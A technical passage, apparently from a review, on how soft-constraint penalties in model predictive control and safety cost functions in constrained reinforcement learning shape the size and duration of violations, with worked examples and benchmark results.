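As ρ grows, the result of this formula approaches the largest violation. When ρ is smaller, every violation near the largest also adds something to the result. With ρ = 1, one violation of 2 and five zeros give 2.52, while six violations of 2 give 3.79. A true peak penalty would be 2 in both cases.

For the drum, the best correction is u = log(5)/(2ρ), up to the maximum of 2:

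| ρ | Correction u | First violation | Each of the next five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 2.08 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.80 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.61 | 3.61 | 0.39 |

The designer can therefore choose any plan between the two extremes. The right ρ depends on the units, because measuring a violation in centimetres instead of metres has the same effect as multiplying ρ by 100. Large values can produce exponentials too big for the computer to store. Richards avoids this by subtracting the largest value before taking the exponentials and adding it back afterwards.

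In his controller, Richards applied the function to each violation separately. This gives a smooth version of the linear penalty, not of the peak over time, although he notes that a smooth peak is also possible. He used the smooth penalty for speed, because it needs no slacks. In a simulation of a moving object with soft limits on its velocity and control force, the controller with slacks worked well with ten solver iterations but failed to converge with seven. The smooth version worked well with five, and gave similar control in about a third of the computing time.

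The smooth penalty is not exact, because its slope does not change suddenly at the limit. With a weight of 3, its slope is 1.5 at the limit and reaches 3 only well beyond it. If each unit of violation gains 2 and ρ is 10, the controller exceeds the limit by 0.07, whereas an ordinary linear penalty of the same weight would prevent any violation. A designer can compensate by raising the weight or tightening the limit.

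## Making the violation as short as possible

A peak penalty can leave a violation in place indefinitely, because staying over the limit longer doesn't increase the penalty. A minimal-time controller instead brings the plant back within its limits as early as possible, but it doesn't penalize how far the plant strays before then. Afonso and Galvão attribute this approach to Rawlings and Muske (1993) and Scokaert and Rawlings (1999). It suits limits where any excess does the same harm, such as when a factory has to scrap everything it makes outside a certain temperature range.

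### Searching for the earliest recovery

The controller divides its plan at a time κ (kappa). Before κ it ignores the limits on the plant's state, and from κ onwards it enforces them as hard limits. Physical limits on the controls apply throughout. The controller then looks for the smallest κ that works from the current state. In Afonso and Galvão's version, the search goes as follows:

1. Solve the problem with every limit in force. If a plan exists, use it.
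2. If not, remove the limits on the state and solve again.
3. Find the step from which the new plan satisfies all the limits anyway, and set κ to that step.
4. Move κ one step earlier and solve the problem with the limits enforced from κ onwards.
5. Repeat step 4 until no plan exists, then use the last plan that worked.

The frictionless vehicle from earlier sections has to get from 1.5 to within 0.5 units of the origin, with limits of 0.1 on its speed and 0.01 on its acceleration. If the plan made without state limits satisfies them all from step 22 onward, the controller then tries to satisfy them from step 21, then 20, and so on. If it can choose the acceleration freely at each step, it succeeds down to step 15 but fails at 14, because even full thrust only brings the vehicle to 0.52 by then.

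That takes eight optimizations after the first two. A plan that meets the limits from step 15 also meets them from step 16, so the search could instead halve the range each time and take at most five. Either search can stop early if time runs out, because the controller always has a working plan, though that plan may recover later than necessary.

The limits apply at every step after κ, and a computer can't check infinitely many steps. Rawlings (1999) explains the usual solution in *Tutorial*. Once the plant is in a certain region around the target, a simple feedback rule keeps it within its limits forever, so the controller only has to check the limits until the plan enters that region. When Afonso and Galvão simulated the same vehicle with a position limit of 1 unit, checking 14 steps was enough.

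The number of steps to check can grow with the distance from the target. In *Robust Output-Feedback MPC with Soft State Constraints*, Løvaas, Seron and Goodwin describe a similar difficulty in Scokaert and Rawlings's soft-constrained controller, which has to lengthen its horizon until the plan ends inside the region. They warn that the controlled plant may become unstable if the horizon is too short.

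### Why the early violations can be large

The objective doesn't penalize violations before κ. The vehicle can reach 0.5 at step 15 without speeding if it thrusts for ten steps and then coasts. It can also accelerate for 12 steps, brake for two and coast for one. This second plan breaks the speed limit, reaching 0.12, but still meets all the limits from step 15. Both plans have the same κ, so a plain minimal-time search doesn't distinguish between them.

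Scokaert and Rawlings dealt with this by minimizing the duration of the violation first and its peak second. The controller keeps κ at its smallest value, adds a slack to the limits before κ, and makes that slack as small as possible. It can then hold κ and the slack fixed while it optimizes the task objective.

Position and speed need separate slacks for this to work. The vehicle is at least 0.995 units outside its position limit at step 1, and a shared slack that large would also allow a speed excess of 0.02 at no extra penalty. With a separate slack for speed, the controller finds the plan that never breaks the speed limit.

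Minimizing the peak violation as a second objective only chooses among equally short plans, so it cannot prevent a deep violation when the earliest recovery requires one. This happens in the earlier two-step example, where the shortest plan was (5, 0).

*Linear MPC with Optimal Prioritized Infeasibility Handling* (Vada, Slupphaug and colleagues, 2001) achieves early recovery by ranking the limits instead of searching over κ. For each limit, later steps rank above earlier ones. The controller minimizes the highest-ranked violation before moving to the next, so for each limit it works backward from the end of the horizon, one step at a time.

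Their example of a strict ranking also shows its danger. With the most important violation listed first, (0.10, 0.01, 10,000) ranks as better than (0.10, 0.011, 0), because a difference of 0.001 in the second violation outweighs a difference of 10,000 in the third. If the earliest steps rank lowest, the controller will accept an early violation of any size if it reduces a later one even slightly.

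Vada and colleagues choose the weights in advance so that a single linear program finds the right plan at each time step. This saves computation while the plant is running, but Hovd points out that the designer has to rework the weights whenever the limits change. In 2004 he knew of no reliable software for calculating the weights.

### The vehicle simulation

In Afonso and Galvão's simulation of this vehicle, the minimal-time search beat a squared penalty with weights of 10 on position and 20 on speed. Each plan had seven free control moves and a prediction horizon of 20 steps. The minimal-time controller switched from accelerating to braking sooner.

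The weights may explain much of the difference. A position excess of 1 unit adds 10 to the penalty, while a speed excess of 0.04 adds only 0.032, so the penalty does little to stop the vehicle from gaining too much speed and having to brake late.

In a second comparison, Afonso and Galvão raised the weights to 100 on position and 10,000 on speed, so the same speed excess would add 16. The lighter weights gave a trajectory closer to that of a controller with no limits on position or speed. Afonso and Galvão did not plot the heavier weights against the minimal-time controller, so it's unclear how much of that controller's lead would have remained.

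Another reason for caution is that their penalty, as printed, has one slack for each side of each limit, not one for every step. If the simulation used that form, it penalized the square of the largest position excess, which occurs at the start, so returning sooner would not have reduced that part of the penalty. The result is therefore weak evidence against a squared penalty on every step.

### Tracing the trade-off between size and duration

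In many plants, according to Rawlings, the size and duration of a violation can both be minimized at once, as in the tank example. In others, particularly those with an inverse response, reducing one greatly increases the other. He shows this with a small plant whose output y depends on an internal state a:

y(t) = 2a(t−1) − a(t)

If the input has no limits, the controller can choose each new value of *a* freely. Consider an output with an upper limit of 1, where *a* has been 1.5 for some time and the output is therefore 1.5. To hold the output at 1, the controller has to lower *a* to 1. But the new value of *a* enters the output with a minus sign, so lowering it raises the output at first.

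If the controller lowers a to 1 in a single step, the output rises to 2 × 1.5 − 1 = 2 and then falls to 1, where it can stay. If the controller leaves a at 1.5, the output never rises but stays half a unit over the limit forever.

To find the plans between these extremes, the designer can fix the duration and minimize the peak:

1. Allow violations on the first D steps only, and enforce the limit from then on.
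2. Minimize the largest violation over those D steps, using one shared slack.
3. Record the result, increase D by one, and repeat until the peak stops falling noticeably.

For this plant, the smallest peak is 0.5/(1 − 0.5^D):

| Steps allowed over the limit | Smallest peak violation | Total violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 2.13 |
| No limit | 0.50 | Grows without end |

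Allowing a second step reduces the peak by a third, but allowing a fourth reduces it by only 0.04. Unless the harm depends almost entirely on the peak, there is little reason to go beyond two or three steps.

Rawlings plots such results as one curve for each starting state. No controller can reach a point below the curve, and a plan above it has a larger peak or a longer duration than necessary. The curve also moves with the size of the disturbance. If a started at 2 instead of 1.5, every peak in the table would double.

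A squared penalty on each step gives violations of 0.75, 0.38, 0.19 and so on, halving each time. This plan is above the curve, because violating by 0.67 for two steps gives a smaller peak and a shorter duration. It isn't necessarily worse, since its violations soon become tiny, and a count that ignored violations below some margin would leave most of them out.

Rawlings stresses that the trade-off is a property of the plant and that controller design can't remove it. The trade-off can be much steeper than in this example. If the factor in the formula for y were 1.1 instead of 2, a one-step recovery would need a peak 11 times the lowest possible one, while a ten-step recovery would need only 1.6 times the lowest. In a plant like that, insisting on the shortest violation is usually a mistake.

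### Counting the steps in violation

A minimal-time search minimizes the time until the plant is back within its limits for good, which can differ from the number of steps in violation. Suppose one plan has violations of (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and another has (2, 0, 0, 0, 1). The plant recovers after three steps under the first plan and after five under the second, but the second plan exceeds the limit on only two steps.

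The minimal-time search selects the first plan, which is right if an operator needs steady conditions before restarting a machine. If each step over the limit spoils one batch of product, the second plan is better, and the controller has to count those steps.

Counting requires a yes-or-no variable b_t for each step. With g_t(x) again standing for the excess at step t, the problem is:

minimize the sum of b_t, subject to g_t(x) ≤ M × b_t, with each b_t equal to 0 or 1

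M is at least as large as any possible violation. The limit holds at step t when b_t is 0, and the plan can exceed it by up to M when b_t is 1. As before, the controller can fix the number of steps with b_t = 1 at its minimum and then minimize the peak violation.

This is a mixed-integer problem, which can be much harder than a linear program. Twenty steps have about a million possible patterns of violation, and two limits over 20 steps have about a trillion. Solvers use branch and bound, which rules out large groups of patterns without checking each one, but its running time is hard to predict. The minimal-time search avoids this because, for each κ, it considers only the pattern that allows violations before κ and none afterwards.

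Rawlings wrote in 1999 that a related mixed-integer problem, in which the controller also chooses the length of its horizon, could not generally be solved in real time. In *NMPC for Limited DOF*, Aliyev and Gatzke (2008) preferred meeting a controller's objectives one after another, with one optimization for each, to using branch and bound. They noted that the controller always has a usable action, even if it isn't the best one. Computers and solvers have improved since then, so a building controller that replans every 15 minutes may well have time to count violations, though a robot controller that replans 1,000 times a second probably doesn't.

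A sensible value for M is the largest violation that the plant could physically reach. If M is too small, it rules out plans that the controller may need. If M is too large, rounding can hide violations. For example, when M is a million, a solver that treats 0.000001 as zero would miss a violation of 1 unit.

### When a linear penalty is close enough

If each b_t can take any value between 0 and 1, this problem reduces to the linear penalty. The smallest b_t that satisfies the constraint is then the violation at t divided by M, so the sum of the b_t is the total violation divided by M.

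No plan can have fewer steps in violation than the smallest possible total violation divided by M, rounded up. If the plan from the linear penalty has exactly that many, its violation is also as short as possible. The designer can check this with little computation.

The same test works for limits that all apply at the same time, such as those on the five pipes. With the excess in each pipe capped at 2.5 units, the linear penalty gave violations of (2.5, 1.67, 0, 0, 0). The total of 4.17 divided by 2.5 is 1.67, so at least two pipes have to be overloaded. The linear plan overloads two, so no mixed-integer solver could reduce the number.

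The test is inconclusive for the two-step example. The linear penalty gave violations of (2, 2), which total 4. The largest possible violation at one step is 5, and 4/5 rounds up to 1. The linear plan has two steps in violation, so a plan with only one might exist, and here it does. When the rounded ratio and the linear plan's count differ, the designer can solve the mixed-integer problem offline for a sample of difficult starting states. If the linear plan's violation is rarely more than one step longer than the shortest possible, the linear plan is a fair substitute.

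### Breaking a traffic rule for the shortest time

Duration can also be a natural measure of how badly a rule is broken. When a parked van blocks its lane, a self-driving car may have to choose between waiting indefinitely and crossing the line. Minimum-violation motion planning looks for the route that breaks the rules least, and some planners score each route by how long it breaks each rule. A route that crosses the line by a metre for 3 seconds would then score better than one that crosses it by 30 centimetres for 8 seconds.

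Other planners measure the size of the violation. *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control* (2015) describes a controller for requirements written in temporal logic, a formal language for rules such as "reach the dock within ten minutes and stay clear of the wall". If no plan meets the requirements, the controller minimizes a single slack that measures how far the plan falls short. The weight on this slack is so large that the controller in effect ignores the running cost until the slack is as small as possible. With a measure like this, a planner facing the parked van would favour the 30-centimetre crossing.

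Whether a shorter or a narrower crossing is better depends on the traffic. A shorter crossing leaves less time for an oncoming car to appear, but a narrower one leaves more room if one does.

### When a disturbance delays the recovery

If the model is exact, replanning doesn't delay a minimal-time recovery. After the first step, the rest of the old plan is still available, so the new plan can recover at least as early. Vada and colleagues use this argument to prove that, if no new disturbances arrive, violations reach zero in finite time under their ranking.

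In the earlier tank example, the pump could lower the level by 0.5 units per step, and the level had to fall from 3 to 1. The first plan predicts recovery at step 4. Suppose that 0.25 units also flow in at each step, and the model doesn't include this inflow. Even if the pump runs at full power throughout, the predicted recovery keeps moving back:

| Step at which the controller plans | Level | Predicted recovery |
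|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Step 4 |
| 1 | 2.75 | Step 5 |
| 3 | 2.25 | Step 6 |
| 5 | 1.75 | Step 7 |
| 7 | 1.25 | Step 8 |

The level reaches 1 at step 8, twice as late as the first plan predicted. If pumping costs money, the level may never reach 1. At a level of 1.25, the controller would remove only the 0.25 units it calculates are necessary, and the inflow would replace them. Every later plan would again predict recovery in one step.

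A better model solves most of this problem. Rawlings describes a controller that treats the difference between predictions and measurements as a constant disturbance, estimates it, and includes the estimate in the next prediction. With the right estimate of the inflow, the first plan would have predicted recovery at step 8. If the inflow could be between 0 and 0.25, the controller should report a recovery time of 4 to 8 steps.

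An inflow of 0.5 would cancel the pump, and a controller whose model left it out would keep predicting recovery in four steps. Rawlings recommends treating a target that requires a permanent violation as a process exception, so that someone investigates it, instead of relaxing the limit. An operator can watch for the same problem by logging the predicted number of steps to recovery. Without new disturbances, this number should fall by one at each step, so a constant value suggests the model is missing something.

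A wrong forecast does more damage when the plan begins with a deep violation. In the boiler drum example, the shortest plan doubled the first violation from 2 to 4 to remove five later ones. If the level would have recovered by itself after the first step, the deeper violation would have achieved nothing. A designer who doubts the forecast therefore has a reason to choose a plan with a longer, shallower violation from the trade-off curve.

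Such a plan needs a fixed recovery date. In Rawlings's plant, a controller that always allows three more steps of violation will keep postponing its recovery, as the treatment works did under a peak penalty. It should instead allow three steps in the first plan, two in the second and one in the third. If a disturbance makes that date impossible, the controller can search for the earliest date still possible and count down to that.

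A squared penalty doesn't set a time by which the violation must end, but the controller's plans can still be reliable. Rawlings simulated another plant with an inverse response under squared penalties with weights of 1, 10, 50 and 100. With no new disturbances, the first plan closely matched what the controller went on to do in each case.

Each search for a new date takes several optimizations, which may take too long for a fast controller. *Relaxed barrier function based model predictive control with hard input constraints* (Castroviejo-Fernandez and Leung, 2025) proposes a controller that can always compute a plan, however far a disturbance pushes the plant. It keeps the limits on the controls hard and replaces the limits on the state with a penalty that starts to rise before the plant reaches them. The penalty is logarithmic until the plant is within a small margin of a limit and quadratic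 from there on, so it stays finite when the plant exceeds the limit.

If the limits on the controls are simple, such as a separate range for each control, the solver can stop after any number of iterations and still return a plan that respects those limits. But the designer can no longer set a time by which violations must end, because the penalty depends on the size of each violation and not directly on how long it lasts.

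## The safety cost charged to a learned agent at each step

An MPC controller uses a model to predict a violation and weighs it against the rest of its plan before acting. Most learned agents have no such model and learn about a violation only from the cost they receive afterwards. The cost function therefore both determines which policy is best and supplies the signal that training uses to find that policy, and it can do one of these well and the other poorly.

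### Penalties and budgets

The simplest way to charge an agent is to subtract the safety cost from its reward. If r_t is the task reward at step t, c_t is the safety cost and w is a fixed weight, the agent receives:

r_t − w × c_t

The alternative, as described earlier, keeps the two numbers apart and limits the expected sum of c_t to a budget d.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that an agent under a budget usually learns to predict both the future reward and the future safety cost from each state. Training makes an action more likely if it brings more reward than usual for that state, and less likely if it brings more cost than usual.

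The relative importance of the two often depends on a Lagrange multiplier λ, which training adjusts as it goes along. If C is the average cost per episode in the latest batch, a typical rule is:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (C − d))

Here η scales each adjustment to λ. λ can rise more in one step than it can fall, because C can be far above the budget but can't go below zero. If the budget is zero, λ can't fall at all. With a budget of 10 and η = 0.1, a batch with C = 60 raises λ by 5, while a batch with no violations lowers it by only 1.

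Many algorithms also discount later costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 100 counts 37% as much as one at the start, so a budget that allows one violation at the start allows almost three around step 100.

### Who decides the shape

Researchers who train an agent on a public benchmark usually adopt its cost function too. In Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, agents incur costs for touching or moving hazards, leaving safe regions and exceeding speed limits. *SB-TRPO* (2025) notes that the scale of these costs depends on the task, so the same budget can be strict in one task and loose in another.

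Building and power-grid benchmarks often use a linear cost. The default reward in *SINERGYM* (2024), a set of simulated buildings, subtracts the number of degrees a room is outside its comfort range, and users can switch to an exponential penalty. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) kept the linear default because the exponential version would give temperature more influence than power use. It also noted that earlier studies had not agreed on which reward works best.

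*Gym-ANM* (2021), a benchmark for managing power grids, adds up how far voltages and power flows exceed their limits and multiplies the sum by the length of the time step.

Other designs apply a fixed penalty. *Reinforcement Learning-based Thermal Comfort Control for Vehicle Cabins* (2017) subtracts 1 whenever the temperature felt by the occupant is outside 24 ± 1 °C, which suits its stated aim of maximizing time in comfort. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, count the steps that break a safety rule and mention that a designer could penalize severe violations more.

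### What a fixed fine encourages

In an earlier example, each unit of violation gained 2, and a hard limit lay 5 units beyond the soft one. Suppose an indicator cost now subtracts 8 for every step in violation, whatever the size of the violation. A violation of 3 units gains 6, for a net loss of 2, while a violation of 5 units gains 10, for a net gain of 2. The agent's best choice is therefore to violate the soft limit by the full 5 units. If the cost is 11, even a 5-unit violation has a net loss of 1, so the best choice is no violation.

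A fixed penalty of any size never makes a moderate violation the best choice, because the penalty stays the same however far the agent exceeds the limit. The agent should either stay within the limit or exceed it by as much as it can.

The gain may also differ between steps. In the table below, the middle column covers three steps with gains of 1, 2 and 3 per unit, where the agent could avoid every violation. The last column covers one step with a gain of 2 per unit, where the agent must violate the constraint by at least 1 unit.

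| Cost | Best violations on three steps | Best violation when 1 unit is unavoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of 8 | 0, 5, 5 | 5 |
| Fine of 11 | 0, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Fine of 1,000 | 0, 0, 0 | 5 |
| Linear, 2.5 per unit | 0, 0, 5 | 1 |
| Squared, weight 1 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 1 |

An indicator cost is the same however deep the violation, so it limits only the time spent in violation. Raising the penalty from 8 to 11 halves that time, but the remaining violation is as deep as before.

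The last column shows a more serious weakness. If the agent incurs a fixed penalty at each step whatever it does, no penalty is large enough to keep the violation small. For example, a robot that the wind has pushed into a forbidden zone could drive through the middle of it, as long as this takes no more steps than leaving by the edge.

A designer can combine a fixed penalty with one that grows with the size of the violation. *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (Wolgast, 2025) does this for agents that control power grids, and uses an automatic search to choose the size of the fixed penalty. In the example, a fixed penalty of 11 plus 3 per unit of violation prevents the avoidable violation and keeps the unavoidable one at 1 unit. The fixed penalty alone can't keep the unavoidable violation at 1 unit, because that requires a penalty per unit that exceeds the gain per unit.

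Wolgast's search can also remove the task objective from the reward whenever the grid breaks a limit, so that the agent gains nothing from violations. The reward then needs a bonus for valid states. Otherwise, when the grid is expensive to run, the agent could score better by slightly exceeding a limit than by meeting all of them.

### What a budget permits

A budget limits how much violation the agent may incur, but allows any pattern of violations with the same safety cost. An agent already under budget has no reason to reduce its violations further.

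Suppose the gain is 2 per unit on each of ten steps, with the same cap of 5 units and a budget of 3:

| Cost | Best use of the budget | Total violation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator (1 per step) | 5 units on any three steps | 15 | 30 |
| Linear | Any pattern that adds up to 3 units | 3 | 6 |
| Squared | 0.55 units on each of the ten steps | 5.5 | 11 |

The three budgets are in different units, so the patterns matter here, not the totals. The indicator budget produces a few violations of full depth, and the squared budget spreads the violation evenly across steps. The linear budget doesn't determine the pattern unless one step offers a slightly higher gain, in which case all 3 units go to that step.

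The shape also affects how smoothly a multiplier can enforce the budget. Under the indicator cost, each full violation gains 10, so the best policy violates on all ten steps when λ is below 10 and on none when λ is above 10. Training may therefore swing between ten violations and none instead of settling at three. Under the squared cost, the best violation on each step is 1/λ, which changes gradually with λ and meets the budget exactly when λ is about 1.8. Real agents act partly at random and face steps that differ, so the swings are usually smaller.

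A very small indicator budget can limit the probability of any violation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost slightly below 1 to each unsafe step and a tiny negative cost to each safe one. These values are set so that if the expected total cost is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most a chosen δ. The probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed that expected number, so it is also at most δ.

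This guarantee can be stricter than necessary. An agent that is unsafe for ten steps in 1% of its episodes has an expected 0.1 unsafe steps per episode, so it fails a test with δ = 0.05 even though 99% of its episodes have no unsafe steps.

When the cost grows with depth, a budget can be hard to translate into physical terms. Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, trained simulated drones to reach a target among four pillars. The cost per step was about 0.14 at half a metre from a pillar, about 1 at its surface, and more inside it. For comparison with their own method, they also trained drones with an existing one that sets a budget on the sum of these costs:

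| Budget | Reached the target | Hit a pillar |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.3% | 4.1% |
| 40 | 97.7% | 92.8% |

Flying half a metre from a pillar for 37 steps, just over a second, uses up a budget of 5. A budget of 40 allows about 25 steps deep inside a pillar. A long, safe flight past obstacles can add up to the same total as a short collision, which may explain why neither budget worked well.

### When training misses the best policy

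Whether an agent finds the best policy depends on how often it stays within the limit during training. Suppose its violation depth is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 unit. If the average depth is 0.5, about 31% of its steps are within the limit, and it can learn that these steps avoid the fine. If the average is 3, only about one step in 740 is within the limit, so the agent may keep violating it even though the fine is 11 and complying would be better.

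A linear cost gives the agent useful feedback however large the violation is, because reducing the violation by a given amount always lowers the cost by the same amount. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) gives this as its reason for choosing a linear cost. A squared cost gives little feedback near the limit, where its slope approaches zero, and random variation in the reward can easily hide such small changes in cost.

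*Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026) reports a similar difference in a supervised-learning experiment, where networks learned to classify handwritten digits with a limit on the error in reconstructing each image. The linear penalty eliminated the violation for many images, while the squared penalty satisfied fewer limits even when its initial weight was large. The networks received exact gradients instead of learning by trial and error, so the result supports the reasoning but does not test it on agents.

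Even a penalty with a large enough weight can fail in training. In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) worked on a competition in which one controller must heat and cool unfamiliar buildings. The competition's score combines energy cost, carbon emissions and discomfort. The discomfort term grows linearly up to 5 degrees outside the comfort range and quadratically beyond that.

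One study first used model predictive control (MPC) to estimate how much energy and carbon the controller could save by allowing more discomfort. The competition score's weight on discomfort was 3.9 times that saving, so the best policy should stay within the comfort range whenever it can. The study then trained agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, in three ways. The first used the competition's fixed weight, the second adjusted a multiplier, and the third replaced each action with the nearest one that a model predicted would keep the room comfortable.

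| Training steps | Discomfort, fixed weight | Discomfort, multiplier | Discomfort, corrected actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 21.9 | 21.3 | 0.14 |
| 400,000 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.10 |
| 1.2 million | 10.1 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| 3 million | 21.2 | 1.6 | 0.13 |

(The figures are the weighted discomfort per step, in thousandths.)

The agents with a fixed weight caused about as much discomfort at the end as they had near the start. In the other runs, the multiplier rose to 50 and 61 times the competition's weight, which may have made the discomfort easier to detect. Chen and colleagues suspect that the fixed weight failed because all the rooms shared one reward, which made the effect of each room's violation harder to distinguish. They did not test this explanation. The figures beyond 400,000 steps come from only two runs of each kind.

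The agents whose actions were corrected kept rooms comfortable from the start, but they used more and more energy after about 1.3 million steps. By 3 million steps, the agents with a multiplier had the best overall score.

Tan and colleagues' drone experiments give clearer evidence that the final weight doesn't determine the outcome. Their method penalizes mainly the worst moments of each flight and lets the multiplier adjust. The multiplier ended at 2.29, and the drones hit a pillar in 0.44% of trials, compared with 99.2% when the same safety cost had a fixed weight of 4.

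The higher weight led to a higher safety cost, so training must have missed the best policy in at least one of the two cases. The multiplier started at 8 and changed during training, so the drones may have learned to avoid pillars while it was high and kept doing so afterwards. Fixed weights of 16 and 32 reduced collisions to 8.7% and 0.3%, but the drones reached their target in only 68% and 19% of trials.

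A fixed weight can still work well with a different cost function. Another existing method, which uses a fixed collision penalty, had no collisions and always reached the target, but it stayed further from the pillars than necessary. When Tan and colleagues doubled the number of pillars without retraining, that method's success rate fell to 58%, compared with 99% for their own method.

### Three penalties for voltage control

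*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compares cost shapes directly. Its agents control the inverters of solar panels, which can raise or lower the voltage by supplying or absorbing reactive power. The voltage at every bus (a point in the network) should stay within 5% of its nominal value. Using reactive power also adds a small cost.

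They tried three voltage penalties. L1 is the absolute deviation from the nominal voltage, and L2 is the squared deviation. The third, which they call "bowl-shape", is nearly flat around the nominal voltage and steep outside the permitted range. The table shows how fast each penalty grows at different deviations:

| Deviation from nominal | L1 | L2 | Bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (permitted) | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
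| 4% (permitted) | 1 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 6% (too large) | 1 | 0.12 | 2 |
| 10% (too large) | 1 | 0.2 | 2 |

L1 and L2 also penalize deviations that the limit permits, so they are not penalties on slack. Under L1, reducing a deviation from 4% to 3% lowers the penalty by as much as reducing one from 6% to 5%, so agents may use reactive power to correct harmless deviations.

Wang and colleagues trained agents with seven algorithms on networks of 33, 141 and 322 buses, with five random seeds for each experiment. They measured power loss and the share of time steps on which every bus was within its range. Taking the median over the algorithms, they found:

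| Network | Agents | Most time within range | Shape they recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 buses | 6 | L1 | L1 |
| 141 buses | 22 | L1, but with the highest power loss | Bowl |
| 322 buses | 38 | L2, also with the lowest power loss | L2 |

L2 did worst on the two smaller networks, which fits its weak signal near the limit, but it did best on the largest one. Wang and colleagues think its gentler slopes may help when many agents have to adapt to one another, which could explain the result on the largest network.

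The comparison changes the strength of the penalty as well as its shape. At the edge of the permitted range, the L1 penalty is 0.05 and the L2 penalty is 0.0025, while the weight on reactive power is the same for both. A fairer test would tune that weight separately for each shape.

*Temporal Prototype-Aware Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (2024) later used the two larger networks with a different training method and found that L1 worked best in most of its experiments. The best shape therefore seems to depend on the algorithm as well as the network.

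Neither measure in Wang and colleagues' study shows how deep the violations were. A bus that is 0.1% outside its range counts the same as one that is 5% outside, so we can't tell from the published results whether L2 produced longer but milder violations than L1 on the smaller networks.

### Charging before the limit

All the costs on slack are zero inside the limit, so an agent has to break the limit before it can learn not to. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) points out that an indicator cost also gives no information about the area around an unsafe state. A robot that hits a wall from one position may have to hit it from several others before it learns to keep away.

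An alternative to indicator costs samples states near a dangerous one and charges the agent according to how often its current policy would choose the unsafe action in those states. In simulated robot navigation and other standard tasks, agents trained this way took far fewer unsafe actions than agents trained with indicator costs. The designer must specify in advance which actions are unsafe in which areas, though the method adds further cases when the robot has an accident.

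In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) studied why agents keep violating limits even with a budget of zero. They trained agents on Safety Gym, an earlier set of robot tasks, using two methods. CPO restricts each update so that the predicted cost stays within the budget, while PPO-Lagrangian adjusts a multiplier on the cost. Both methods brought the average cost down to about 0.5 per episode when that was the budget, but neither eliminated violations when the budget was zero.

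He and colleagues then changed the budget or the cost function:

| Change | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of −1 | No violations, much less reward | Little change |
| Charge for distance moved towards an obstacle | No violations, poor reward | Almost no violations, good reward |
| Fixed charge for any move towards an obstacle | No violations, very poor reward | Almost no violations, very poor reward |
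| Charge for moving closer, credit for moving away | Violations continue | Violations continue |
| Extra cost found by automatic search | No violations, somewhat less reward | No violations, somewhat less reward |

The credit in the fourth row defeats the purpose of the charge. Without discounting, the charges and credits add up to the difference between the robot's first and last distances from the obstacle. A robot that drives into a hazard and out again can therefore end the episode with no net charge.

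The automatic search started with 50 small neural networks that each calculated an extra cost from the robot's distance sensors. He and colleagues trained agents with each network, kept the 10% of networks that led to the fewest violations, altered them at random and repeated the process. The best network added a cost when the robot was close to a hazard. It also eliminated violations with a different type of obstacle, a different task and a wheeled robot. It worked with a four-legged robot only for PPO-Lagrangian, because CPO did not learn the task.

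This extra cost in effect moved the limit inwards. Tripling the size of the area around each hazard where agents incur a cost also eliminated violations, but the agents earned less reward.

The study describes the original costs as indicators, but the formulas in its appendix use an indicator only for the fixed obstacles. The cost of entering a hazard grows linearly with depth. The results are therefore good evidence that where a cost begins matters, but they don't show whether an indicator or a linear cost works better beyond the limit.

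*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also gives the agent a signal before any violation, by rewarding it for staying within its limits. This reward gradually turns into a penalty as the agent crosses them.

### Costs that level off, clipping and early endings

A cost that grows without limit can destabilize the multiplier through the lopsided adjustments described earlier. Tan and colleagues compared one such cost with a bounded version that levels off at 2 deep inside an obstacle and fades slowly outside it. The multiplier settled with the bounded cost but kept growing throughout training with the unbounded one, because a collision raised it sharply and a safe flight barely lowered it.

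A cost that levels off is more like a fixed penalty, since further depth adds little. The effect was mild for the drones, as the cost still rose from about 1 per step at a pillar's surface to about 1.6 at its centre, 0.7 metres in. If violations can be much deeper than that, the cost should level off at a greater depth.

Many simulators clip an impossible action to the nearest possible one, which can remove the signal altogether. Wolgast gives the example of a wind turbine that can produce only 50% of its maximum power because there is little wind. If the agent requests 60% or 80%, the turbine produces 50% in both cases and the reward is the same, so the agent can't learn which request was closer to being possible.

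*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) keeps this information by charging for the difference. Its nine benchmarks cover problems such as scheduling a chemical plant, managing stock and running batteries on a power grid. In the battery task, the simulator clips any value outside its range and charges for the amount clipped. A similar charge for the turbine would be three times as high for a request of 80% as for one of 60%.

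Such a cost measures how far the agent's requests were from being possible, which may differ from the harm they would have caused. The simulated battery never leaves its range, whatever the agent requests, but a real one might if nothing clips the requests.

Some of these benchmarks also assign costs to several kinds of violation. In the power-system planning task, the agent incurs costs for installing too many generators in a region and for failing to meet demand. If a single budget covers both, the agent can use all of it on failing to meet demand. Ramanujam and colleagues found that existing safe-learning algorithms could handle some of the nine tasks but had fundamental difficulties with others. They did not vary the shape of the costs, so the results don't show how much of the difficulty came from that shape.

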